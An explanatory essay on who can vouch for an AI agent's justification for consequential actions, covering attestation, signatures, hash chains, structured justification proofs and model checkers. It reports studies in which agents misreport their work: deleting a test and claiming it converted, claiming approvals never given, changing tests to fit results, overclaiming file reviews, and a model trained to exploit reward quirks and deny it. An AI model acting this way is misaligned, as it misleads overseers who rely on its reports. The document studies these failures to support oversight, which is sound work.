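# Who can vouch for an AI agent's justification when the agent writes its own evidence

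## What does an agent's justification claim, and what can someone else's word add?

An AI agent is a language model that can act by using outside tools. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the model's tool requests, returns the results and lets the model choose its next step. Agents change live software, send payments and query regulated data, often with nobody watching each step. The operator (the organisation that deploys and runs the agent) can require a justification before any consequential action. The justification states why the action should be allowed and gives the facts it relies on. But the agent or its harness usually writes down those facts too.

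Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security. An attestation is a statement by an identified party that something is true, usually signed so that others can check who made it. The attester makes the statement, and the relying party is the person or system that uses it to decide what to do. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) set out these roles for the fairly narrow purpose of letting one computer on a network find out whether another is in the state it should be in. An agent's justification covers much more than the state of a machine.

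Suppose a coding agent has written a fix for a flaw in a company's web service and asks to deploy it to production, the live system that customers use. The agent says that the tests pass, two people approved the change, and a security scan found no serious vulnerability. The relying party is whoever or whatever decides whether to allow the release, perhaps a manager or an automated gate. At face value, these are good reasons to approve it.

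### When the agent writes all of it

Suppose, though, that the agent wrote the tests, ran them, summarised the results and recorded the approvals. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) considers almost exactly this arrangement and calls it "a polished form of self-attestation". Self-attestation is attestation by the party whose conduct is in question.

An agent's justification can be flawed without any dishonesty. An agent that keeps trying until its tests pass may satisfy the tests but not the specification. If it misreads the specification, it can build the same mistake into both the code and the tests, so the tests pass anyway. It may also write correct code but test only the behaviour it thought of, so that a later change can break the rest unnoticed. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes all three problems, but only incomplete testing appeared in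 its experiment. The agent's programs for three small services were correct in all 15 runs, but its tests for one service never caught two planted faults, one of them in the identifier that stops a retried payment from going through twice.

The shared misreading shows up on harder tasks. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a task about how a material hardens under load, in which the model Kimi K3 put the same wrong reading of a parameter into its program and its expected test results. The program passed its own tests but failed four of five outside checks. In 30 of the cases examined in the paper (12%), the agent dealt with a discrepancy by changing the test or its reading of the result. In another 15, it changed the code after testing and submitted the new version unchecked, so the passing tests applied only to the earlier version. A passing self-test is some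 evidence that a program works, but not much. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop software features in stages, 52.7% of the stages that ended with a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests.

An agent's summary can also omit or misstate what it did. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined real coding sessions for the research group Transluce and found an agent that deleted a test it could not convert, then reported the tests as converted. Other agents claimed approvals that review agents had not given. Severe cases like these were rare, but simpler omissions are not. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that agents left some of the assigned files unopened in two-thirds of runs, mostly without telling the user.

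If the only record of the approvals is a line in the agent's own log, the relying party has only the agent's word that two people agreed. The approvals are then weaker evidence than they seem, since they look sturdier only because they are supposed to come from people. The scan has a similar weakness, because whoever runs it chooses which files to scan and what counts as serious.

### Six claims in one request

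A relying party that accepts the coding agent's request accepts several claims at once, and they need different evidence. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), an expired draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), separates four questions: who is acting, whether the actor has permission, who vouches for it, and what others can verify. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) borrows another distinction from financial auditing, between whether the recorded events happened (occurrence) and whether the record includes every event (completeness). Applied to the coding agent, these distinctions give the following claims.

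| Claim | In the coding agent's request | Do signatures and hash chains settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | The test report came from the party named on it | Yes, if the key is known and safe |
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the report or the log since | Yes, if someone else holds a checkpoint of the log |
| Occurrence | The tests ran and passed, and two people did approve | No |
| Completeness | No failed run, worse scan or objection is missing | No |
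| Authorisation | The two people had the right to approve, and approved this exact build | No |
| Sufficiency | These facts are enough to justify this deployment | No |

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one secret and one public. The signer's software combines the secret key with a document to produce a string, and anyone can check that string against the document and the public key. If one character of the document changes, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text.

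Hash chains do a similar job for a log. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data does. Each entry in the chain includes the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry has to recompute all the later ones. A party that controls the whole log can recompute them and sign the result again. The chain exposes the rewrite only if somebody else holds a checkpoint, which is a copy of an earlier hash to compare with.

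Both devices protect a record only after someone has written it. If the agent writes "all tests passed" without running any, signs the entry and chains it to the last one, every check will still succeed. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, builds a scheme around this limit, listing for each mechanism the property it supports, the assumption behind it and what it leaves open. A signature supports provenance, assuming that the key is well protected and belongs to the named signer, but leaves the signer's honesty open. A logging component supports the claim that an event passed through it, but not the stronger claim that every event did. A recorded approval supports the claim that somebody recorded a decision under some policy. The approver's role, the scope of the permission and the version of the policy all need separate checking, and even those checks don't show whether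 the approver understood the consequences. The scheme is conceptual and Brömme reports no experiment with it, but it is useful when people call a record "verifiable" without saying what can be verified.

Completeness is the hardest of these to pin down, and Brömme offers a rough measure:

C = M / N

Here N is the number of records that a policy requires, and M is the number of those that exist and have been validated. If the company's release policy requires a test report, two approvals and a scan, and one approval is missing, C is 3/4. N must come from the policy, not the log. An auditor who counts only what the log contains finds three records out of three and overlooks the absent approval. Even if C = 1, the agent could have run an extra scan that failed and left it out of the log. C would not reveal this, because the policy did not require the extra scan. Zhao proves, under an explicit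 model, that records written only by the audited side can never establish a claim that an unrecorded action could falsify.

An authorisation record has to identify the action approved, as well as who approved it and when. In a hypothetical teaching example from Zhao, a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent emails a press address after somebody clicks to confirm in its chat window. The agent's log records the confirmation, but the authorisation server, a separate system that issues and records permissions, has no grant for that recipient and that attachment. The email therefore violates the firm's policy, whatever the person who clicked intended. Approvals for the coding agent likewise have to name the build, because the agent may change a line on Tuesday after two people have approved Monday's version. *Governing Actions, Not Agents (2026)* proposes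 that each signed statement include an identifier for one requested action, so that a statement issued for one request fails the check for any other.

A person, not a device, has to judge whether evidence is sufficient. As Dykstra points out, a passing test is evidence about the behaviour it exercises, and a release manager still has to decide whether that behaviour is the part that matters. Others can, however, check whether the facts meet a rule that somebody wrote down beforehand. Zhao therefore asks that, before anyone looks at the evidence, a claim name its policy, its scope, the records that would settle it and the writer of each record. "Our agent is safe" fails this requirement because it names none of them.

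### What a structured justification contains

He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, propose a fixed form for all this, which they call a Justification Proof. It is a data structure with five fields, and they deliberately exclude the agent's explanation of its own reasoning:

JP = (M, S, Π, R, B)

M is the mutation, the exact change the agent proposes. S is the context, a snapshot of the facts relevant to the decision. Π is the policy, including its version. R is the risk assessment, which also sets how much approval the action needs. B is the boundary, the most an approval can permit: which action, on which resource, for how long and under what obligations.

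In the paper's example, an agent wants to shut down a cloud server because it "appears unused". The proof replaces that phrase with the server's traffic, its owner, the systems that depend on it, any protection tags and any open incidents. If the request is approved, the agent receives a temporary credential to shut down only that server within five minutes, and the system checks again for live traffic before it acts. For the coding agent, M would name the build and the service. S would hold the test results, the scan and the state of the live system. Π would hold the release policy, which requires two approvals, and B would hold permission to deploy that build once, within a short time.

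The agent submits a request but does not fill in the form. A separate component collects the context from inventories, incident records and similar sources. This is better than letting the agent justify its own request, but how much better depends on where the component gets its information. If it takes the test results from a file that the agent wrote, those results still rest on the agent's word.

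"A proof alone is a claim," He and Yu write, so they put the same proof before several evaluators. Their prototype has seven evaluators of five kinds. Two check policy, two check dependencies, one assesses risk, one simulates the effect, and one, the human channel, passes difficult cases to a person. A low-risk action needs three approvals from at least two kinds of evaluator, and a high-risk action needs four from at least three kinds. The dependency checkers and the human channel can also veto actions on protected resources. In a simulation of 10,000 requests, the system blocked or escalated all 2,400 unsafe ones, while an ordinary policy check let 336 of them through. Without the requirement for agreement, 61 of 200 malformed evaluator outputs would have led to approval.

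Those numbers show that the mechanism enforces its own rules. He and Yu built the workload and chose the kinds of failure in it, and they say the results do not establish that the policies are right. They also warn that evaluators with the same data source or the same blind spot protect less than their number suggests. More importantly, their threat model treats the agent as untrusted but assumes that nobody has compromised the component that builds the proof, the evaluators, the broker that issues credentials or the store that keeps the evidence, so the relying party has to trust those components instead of the agent.

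### Where the checking stops

A further check can't remove the need for that assumption, because the check relies on an assumption too. Suppose the release manager believes the test report because the company's test server signed it. The manager believes that the key belongs to the test server because a directory says so, and trusts the directory because of whoever administers it. This chain of reasons can go on without end, return to where it started, or stop. An endless chain never produces a decision, and a circular one adds nothing because it is still self-attestation. So the checking stops at a trust anchor, which is a party, key or program that the relying party takes as reliable without further proof.

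In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) asked how far anyone should trust a statement that a program contains no hidden malicious code, and suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote it. Thompson altered a compiler, the tool that turns the source code people read into the program a machine runs, so that it would plant a back door whenever it compiled the login program. A second alteration made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. Thompson could then delete the malicious lines from the source, and the back door would still return with every new build, even though reading the source could not reveal it. A reviewer who checks the coding agent's patch line by line is likewise still trusting every tool used to turn that patch into the live service.

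Ordinary mistakes are enough to cause trouble at this level. Sion and April had existing language models check an agent's code by writing new tests for it, then found that their own test software had been calling every test without its arguments. Of the 323 checker-written tests they had counted as invalid, 282 had failed for this reason. The agent's replies had contained a clue, because it had rejected the complaints about its code and correctly explained why they were unfounded.

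Adding an auditor does not solve the problem either. Brömme leaves open who assesses the assessor, and doubts whether evidence about the audit would do more than move the same trust problem up a level. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence (2026)* tries to base trust on a chip that reports the state of the machine, because an agent's evidence otherwise comes from inside the system in doubt. This is a better basis for checking whether the platform is the one the operator claims, but it does not help establish whether two people approved the patch.

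Some anchors are still better than others. Sharif observes that when an agent generates a key while running and signs its work with it, a stranger has no reason to accept the signature, because nothing connects the key to anyone the stranger already trusts. A key that the company's identity team issued to the test server before the agent started work is a much better anchor. Someone else's word can add an anchor of this sort, outside the agent's control and based on independent access to the fact in question.

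### Who might vouch, and how to judge them

Four main parties could vouch for an agent's justification. The agent itself is closest to the work and has the most at stake. A second model, here called a checker, can read the patch and the tests without having worked on them. The operator can draw on its own systems, such as the test server and the authorisation server, and on a registry that lists which agents it has approved and for what. Outside authorities include auditors, certifiers and other bodies that are supposed to be independent of the operator.

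The same three tests apply to each of them, and the first is whether the attester can know if the claim is true. A checker that sees only the agent's summary cannot confirm that the software tests ran, however capable it is, but a simple test server that ran them can. That server has no evidence of whether two people understood what they approved. An attester can therefore pass this test for one of the six claims and fail it for another.

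An attester that knows about a problem may still gain by approving. The operator wants the fix released, and an auditor may want next year's contract. For a model, "gain" may be the wrong word for whatever its training has rewarded, but the practical worry is the same, that it will know about a problem and not report it. Dykstra's remedy is to keep the mechanism that judges a claim as separate as possible from the workflow that produced it.

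The remaining test is what happens if the attester is wrong. When a colleague signs off on a bad release, others can question them, and the employer can penalise them or withdraw their right to approve. Dykstra argues that delegation between people was safe, to the extent it was, because institutions spent centuries building such consequences, and that an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation assigns someone responsibility. If the coding agent's fix takes down the service, and the agent produced all the tests, the summary and the record of approvals, the company may find that no person made the decision, even though its file on the decision is complete.

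## How far can an agent vouch for its own work?

If the release manager asks the coding agent whether the tests really passed, the agent can draw on the whole run. It chose every command, and the output of each command went into its context, the text that a model works from. A reviewer who arrives later has to piece the run together from a patch and a log. Asking the agent also takes little extra computation, because the model has already processed the run. And developers can train models to answer such questions honestly, perhaps even about conduct that nobody else would notice. Some experiments support this last reason for taking self-attestation seriously.

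### Training a model to own up

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models to write what they call confessions. The model first answers the request, then writes a separate report on its own conduct. Training rewards the answer for how well it does the task and the confession only for its honesty. Because the rewards are separate, admitting to a shortcut doesn't lower the reward for the answer, whereas it would lower a single reward that covered both.

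*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method achieved low false-negative rates, meaning the models seldom failed to report misbehaviour. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) followed up with a closer analysis of what the training does and a preliminary comparison with monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The low rate is encouraging, but the training needs a judge to decide whether each confession is honest. If that judge overlooks some kind of misbehaviour, the model may never learn to confess it, and a false-negative rate measured with the same judge would not count those failures.

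Dietz and colleagues tried a related idea on a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to exploit invented quirks in its reward scheme and to deny doing so. When asked directly, the model admitted nothing. They put an "honest persona" into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software can switch on and off. The adapter stays off while the model does its work, so training the adapter cannot change that work. The software then switches it on and asks the model for a review that ends in pass or fail. With the adapter on, the model flagged 96.6% of the affected responses and passed 95.3% of the clean ones. It often named the quirk too, such as a reward for mentioning a country's population in brackets. An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B that read the same responses flagged only 46.1% of the affected ones.

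This is good evidence that a model can hold information about its own conduct that its output does not reveal. However, the comparison favours the insider, because the outside reader did not know about the quirks. Checking whether a test ran also requires no inside knowledge. Dietz and colleagues trained each configuration only once. When they let the persona work from the main model's unaltered internal states, which should give the most direct access, overall accuracy fell from 96.0% to 84.8% in one configuration and to 87.3% in another. A relying party would also have to trust the operator to train the adapter properly and switch it on.

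*Spilling the Beans* reports that training a model to admit factual mistakes in simple question-answering also makes it more likely to admit to hidden objectives under interrogation, even under pressure to conceal them. In the original training, the trainers supplied the mistakes that the model admitted to. A follow-up, *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, used the model's own wrong answers instead, and this worked less well. That would be odd if the training taught a model to look back at what it had done. Perhaps it teaches a general willingness to admit things, which is useful but isn't the same as accurate recall.

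A model may also contain information that it cannot report. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) collects some of the evidence. Orgad and colleagues compared two ways of telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones, scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier that read the model's internal states scored 0.85, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. Lindsey planted known concepts in models' internal states and asked the models about those states. The most capable models succeeded in about 20% of trials under the best conditions.

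### What agents say they did

Those experiments concern what training might achieve, but the accounts that agents give today are much less impressive. The finding that agents left assigned files unopened in two-thirds of runs comes from OverclaimBench, which Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues describe in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). They define an overclaim as a report of work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do, regardless of what the agent intended or how good the finished work is.

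Smyth and colleagues ran each of twelve models 20 times on each of five file-review jobs. One job was a release check, in which the agent had to give a go or no-go on shipping a payments service. The others were a security audit, a review of infrastructure settings, a check of some mathematical proofs and a planning brief based on a software team's backlog. All the files for a job fitted into every model's context, so no agent had to skip any for lack of room. The eight commercial models ran in their makers' own command-line tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs, which left 1,140 runs.

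The study measured coverage generously, counting a file as read if even one line found in no other file of the job appeared in the output of a tool that the agent or its helpers had used. By this standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. A judge model then compared each final report with the list of files read. Of the 774 reports from incomplete runs, 409 explicitly claimed a complete review and 213 didn't mention the gap, so 80.4% were misleading. This share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

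Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four defects in each set of files to see whether the gaps mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, while agents that had read something from every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted to gaps missed the most, 76.8%, but their users at least knew that the review was partial. Agents missed defects mainly because they had not read all the relevant evidence. They reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read, and 1.8% of the rest.

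These rates don't carry over to every task. The researchers tested only five jobs, and made them demanding partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. Still, the result weakens the argument that the agent is the best witness because it saw the whole run. Each overclaim contradicted evidence that was already in the agent's context. More thorough work did not make the reporting more honest either. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, instructing agents to delegate parts of the review to helper agents raised the share of complete reviews. But when a delegated review was still incomplete, the agent failed to disclose the gap in 83–100% of cases, depending on the model.

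Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is responsible. If graders see only a convincing summary, a model can earn the same reward for claiming to have finished as for finishing, and claiming takes less work when the task is long. They did not test this, but OpenAI similarly attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders rewarding attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that change and were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Training can therefore make a model honest in one setting without guaranteeing that it will be honest in others.

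*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a way to predict, before training begins, whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it cannot support. It also offers a training schedule that avoids this. The experiments used small open models on a synthetic task, a coding task and school mathematics. It is unknown whether the prediction holds for larger models or open-ended work.

Long file reviews might be an unusually bad case. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied everyday work. They sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, and compared each report with the record of the work that came before it. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went further than the record could support. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%),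 and three or more in 57. Many of these claims are far milder than the deleted test and invented approvals that Transluce found, but a relying party can't tell the mild ones from the serious ones by reading the report.

Yang and colleagues sorted errors into types using a separate set of 339 claims that the agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. They found eleven subtypes in four categories. The shares add up to slightly over 100% because a claim can belong to more than one category.

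| Category | Share of claims | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Wrong quantities; wrong history of actions; wrong results of checks | The agent reported 14 pending to-do files when the directory listed 10 |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Wrong source; wrong object; wrong version | The agent edited one screen and credited the change to another |
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | Unfinished work; conditions the code does not handle; an intermediate result taken as proof that a feature works | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
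| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Unsupported causes; incorrect rules | The agent blamed one audio component for silence without isolating it |

One case closely resembles the coding agent's request. An agent sent off a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy". It had done real work, and the healthy result it cited was real, but that result named an older version of the software. Later checks found that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started. A manager who checked only whether the service was up would have found nothing wrong. Test results and scans therefore have to name the build they cover, just as approvals do.

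Yang and colleagues also built a detector from the taxonomy. It gives the model GPT-6 Astra a report and the record of the preceding work, and tells it to check the kinds of claim that tend to go wrong. Across 2,356 claims, the detector caught 86.98% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims, it caught 59.71%, and 78.75% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The detector scored 93.06% on macro-F1, which averages performance on faithful and unfaithful claims, compared with 80.42% for the simple request. This is a good result for checking reports against records, but the detector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, and it depends on the accuracy of the record, which the harness usually writes.

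### Can a model find its own mistakes?

Even a perfectly honest agent can disclose only the faults it can find. It needs no great insight to avoid claiming that it read a file it never opened, but it cannot disclose that a patch fails under some condition it never considered.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes made their answers worse. But Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the reasoning of a range of open-weight models and found that the models often corrected them as they went on, sometimes without saying so. This held even for models without special training in long reasoning. However, models may find their own errors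 harder to notice than planted ones.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on errors they had actually made. Mathematical experts graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to recent olympiad-level problems. The models generally judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly, so checking was easier than solving. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in the other models'. Its errors may have been the hardest to spot, since GPT-5 also did worst on them, so this result is not clear evidence that Gemini was lenient towards its own work.

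Training a model to answer better does not necessarily make it better at checking answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. One version was rewarded for right answers, and the other only for right verdicts on its own solutions, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Each version then judged solutions written by a different model. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, judged with 45.58% accuracy before training, 45.95% after training on answers and 62.31% after training on verdicts. The models trained on verdicts also kept their ability to solve problems. The largest solved about as many as the version trained on answers, while writing about a quarter as much.

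For the largest model, though, with 7 billion parameters, the three accuracies were 64.46%, 68.84% and 69.50%. Training on answers had brought most of the improvement, so the contrast may not matter much for frontier models. A more basic limit is that Chen and colleagues had a reference answer for every problem, so they could tell the model which of its verdicts were right. Someone training a coding agent to judge whether a deployment is safe has no reference answers for most of what matters.

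An imperfect check can also do harm if the agent keeps acting on it. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) built a loop in which a model judges its own answer and, if it thinks the answer is wrong, looks for the first faulty step and reasons again from there. With one self-check per round, the eight models tested, which had 3 to 120 billion parameters, flagged 68.3% of wrong answers and accepted 66.9% of right ones. By the end, the loop had made 10.9% of the initially right answers wrong and corrected only 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. At those rates, a model that began with 60 right answers out of 100 would lose six or seven of them and gain two or three.

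The problem worsened with repetition because the models became steadily worse at recognising a right answer in later rounds. Taking nine verdicts per round did not solve it. When the loop acted on any single adverse verdict, it broke 21.4% of right answers and fixed 8.1% of wrong ones. When it required all nine to agree, it broke 6.0% and fixed 3.5%. The loop fixed more than it broke only after a simple safeguard was added. If the model judged its answer wrong but could not find the error, or if it ran out of rounds, the software discarded the corrections and went back to the first answer.

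The models were much better at fixing wrong answers than at finding them. With outside feedback on which answers were wrong, the same method improved their results by 20–40%. A failing test on an independent server gives a coding agent this kind of feedback.

### A model's readiness to accept its own errors

None of this shows whether a model is more lenient towards its own errors than towards others. It may accept its own errors because it accepts most answers, or because those errors are hard for any checker to spot. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities using questions about medical images. Six open-weight models answered questions from five datasets, and each model then judged whether answers were correct. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average.

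The researchers then took answers already known to be wrong and had every model judge the errors of all six. Each judgment took place in a fresh context, with no sign of which model had written the answer. A statistical model allowed for the fact that some models accept more answers in general, and that some models' errors are more convincing to everybody. What remained was the effect of a model judging its own error, which Jin and colleagues express as an odds ratio:

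OR = [p_own / (1 − p_own)] / [p_other / (1 − p_other)]

Here p_own is the chance that a model accepts a wrong answer of its own, and p_other is the chance that it accepts a comparable wrong answer from another model. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. If authorship made no difference, the ratio of the two odds would be 1. For the six models, it ranged from 2.32 to 8.53. If a model accepted another model's wrong answer half the time, it would accept a comparable one of its own about 70% of the time at a ratio of 2.32 and about 90% at 8.53.

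The model repeating its own mistake is a more likely explanation than the model favoring its own work, since the models were not told whose answers they were judging. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem again, the new answer matched or was compatible with the original error in 79.0% of cases. Feedback then reinforced the errors. In a five-round loop, the model revised its answers using its own verdicts. The loop corrected at most 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, while between 66.9% and 96.0%, depending on the dataset, were still wrong at the end and had the model's approval.

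The researchers got better results by replacing the general question "is this right?" with a narrow one. The model first finds a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival answer. It then looks for that detail in a fresh context, without seeing either answer, and only afterwards works out which answer the observation supports. This cut the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that did not depend on the proposed answer. The models were small, and medical images seem to be a hard case, since wrong answers to general image questions were accepted less often. But the idea transfers easily to software. A coding agent is more likely to catch its own mistake if it must state which output would show the fix to be broken, and then check for that output, than if it rereads its patch and declares it correct.

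### Judging work in the same conversation

Jin and colleagues gave every check a fresh context. Many agents instead review their work in the same conversation where they did it, and Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that this adds another bias. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, some from the user and some from the model. The researchers asked ten models to rate the same actions under different arrangements. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's turn at the start of a new conversation. In a second, it appeared in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

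In one test, Khullar and colleagues had a model rate code patches it had written for real software problems, and used the problems' official tests to establish which patches worked. They scored the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patches in a new conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply. Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, which makes self-rating less useful for catching broken code.

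The researchers also planted comments in code files that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, the models were five times more likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as their own work. In a simulated email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but at 0 in the original conversation. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

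Naming the author had little effect. When a prompt in a new conversation attributed the patch to the model itself or to another model, the average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. The position of the work in the conversation mattered far more than the label. It also mattered whether the model had really written the work. In the patch test, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 when another model's patch was placed in the rating model's own turn. A developer who tests a self-review system on a fixed set of examples may therefore miss the problem and deploy the system in the situation where it fails. Allowing more reasoning before the rating gave no consistent improvement.

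Khullar and colleagues say that the failures they found are relatively easy to avoid by presenting the work in a new conversation. Their tasks were simple, so the size of the effect in long agent runs is uncertain. This remedy also removes some of the appeal of self-attestation. Asking the agent at the end of a run whether its work is safe to deploy takes little effort, but that question is the one most exposed to the bias. A fresh copy of the model avoids the bias, but it did not see the run and has to work from whatever record it is given. Jin and colleagues' results show that it may also repeat the original's mistakes.

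### When the agent doubts itself

Suppose the coding agent concludes that the patch is safe, then reviews its work and judges that conclusion unjustified. Agolli argues that the agent need not abandon the conclusion, because the review is also a judgment, and the process that produced it may rely on poorer information than the process it criticises.

The argument relies on a distinction between two kinds of evidence. First-order evidence bears directly on the question, such as the source code when the question is whether the patch is safe. Higher-order evidence bears on whether the reasoning about the question was sound. A warning that investigations like this one usually go wrong is higher-order evidence, and it may be misleading in a particular case. Philosophers call a thinker epistemically akratic if they believe something while also judging that belief unjustified. Many philosophers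 consider this irrational. Some say that the thinker should give up the belief because of the warning, and others that if the warning is misleading, the thinker should instead give up the judgment that the belief is unjustified. A third group says that the thinker may keep both.

Agolli thinks the best case for dropping the belief is practical. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, a reliable evaluator warns an agent about its reasoning. The warning is accurate in 900 cases, and the reasoning was sound in the other 100. The agent gets one point for keeping a sound conclusion, loses one for keeping an unsound one, and gets nothing for giving a conclusion up. An agent that always gives up its conclusion scores 0, while one that never does scores 100 − 900 = −800. If the agent can't tell accurate warnings from inaccurate ones, it should give up its conclusion every time.

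But suppose the process that decides whether to keep a conclusion can use an internal signal, such as a measure of confidence, that the agent's self-assessment cannot use. The signal is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the unsound ones. An agent that keeps a warned conclusion only when the signal is present keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 unsound ones, and scores 50. It now does better by keeping some conclusions that its self-assessment rejects.

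Agolli then gives the self-assessment some useful information of its own, so that it judges 920 of the 1,000 cases correctly. Letting it veto the agent's conclusions still lowers the score from 50 to 37. A veto makes a difference only where the agent would keep a conclusion and the self-assessment rejects it. This happens in 101 cases in the example, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of them.

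Agolli acknowledges choosing these numbers to show that such a case is possible. A real agent would fit the case if it had a signal that tracks sound reasoning and used that signal when somebody challenged its conclusion, but could not use it to assess itself. Some evidence supports parts of this. Besides the classifier that beat a model's own reports, Agolli cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which a model's internal confidence predicted whether it would change its answer after contrary advice. But these studies measured whether answers were correct, and a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. No study has yet measured a signal of soundness, or shown that such a signal guides an agent that cannot use it to assess itself.

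A narrower part of the argument does not need such a signal. If developers train an agent until its conclusions and self-assessments agree, the agreement can come from better reasoning, or equally from the agent learning to approve whatever it already believes, which Agolli calls an echo. A relying party who sees only the agreement cannot tell which has happened.

Agolli would let an adverse self-assessment trigger a check but not decide the outcome. In the example, if a check takes 0.2 points off the score and reveals whether the reasoning was sound, the agent scores higher by checking the 101 disputed conclusions before reporting them and reporting the approved ones unchecked. If the coding agent admits doubt about its patch, that is a good reason to hold the release and run the tests on a server the agent does not control, even though the patch may be fine. The agent's approval of its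 own patch deserves less weight, because a self-assessment that was only an echo would have been favorable too.

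## When does a second model's check add evidence?

The release manager can also give the coding agent's request to a checker, a second model that accepts or rejects the justification. The verdict is still only a model's opinion, and how much evidence it adds depends on how good the checker is, what it can look at, and how often it is wrong on the same cases as the agent or another checker.

### Why use a checker at all

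Checking can take much less work than producing. An agent may search a whole codebase for a fix that works, while a checker needs to find only one input that breaks it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI runs on its own engineers' code. Using a small fraction of the author model's computation, the reviewer caught a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed. It comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments lead to a change in the code.

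The Qwen Team (2026) argues nearly the opposite in *The Verification Horizon*, saying that coding agents now produce complex solutions easily and that checking them reliably has become the harder problem. Both views can be right, because one failing test refutes the claim that a patch works, but no single test shows that the patch is safe to deploy. So a checker's rejection, if backed by a reproducible failure, is much stronger evidence than its approval.

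A separate checker also has no earlier conversation to stay consistent with. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue that training an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle. OpenAI therefore gives the approval decision to a separate agent with no other job. That agent approves about 99% of the requests it reviews and refused 90.3% of synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

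Models are also fast enough to review every risky action, which people do badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while a model check blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in the result. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, and a manager responsible for a live service would probably do better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

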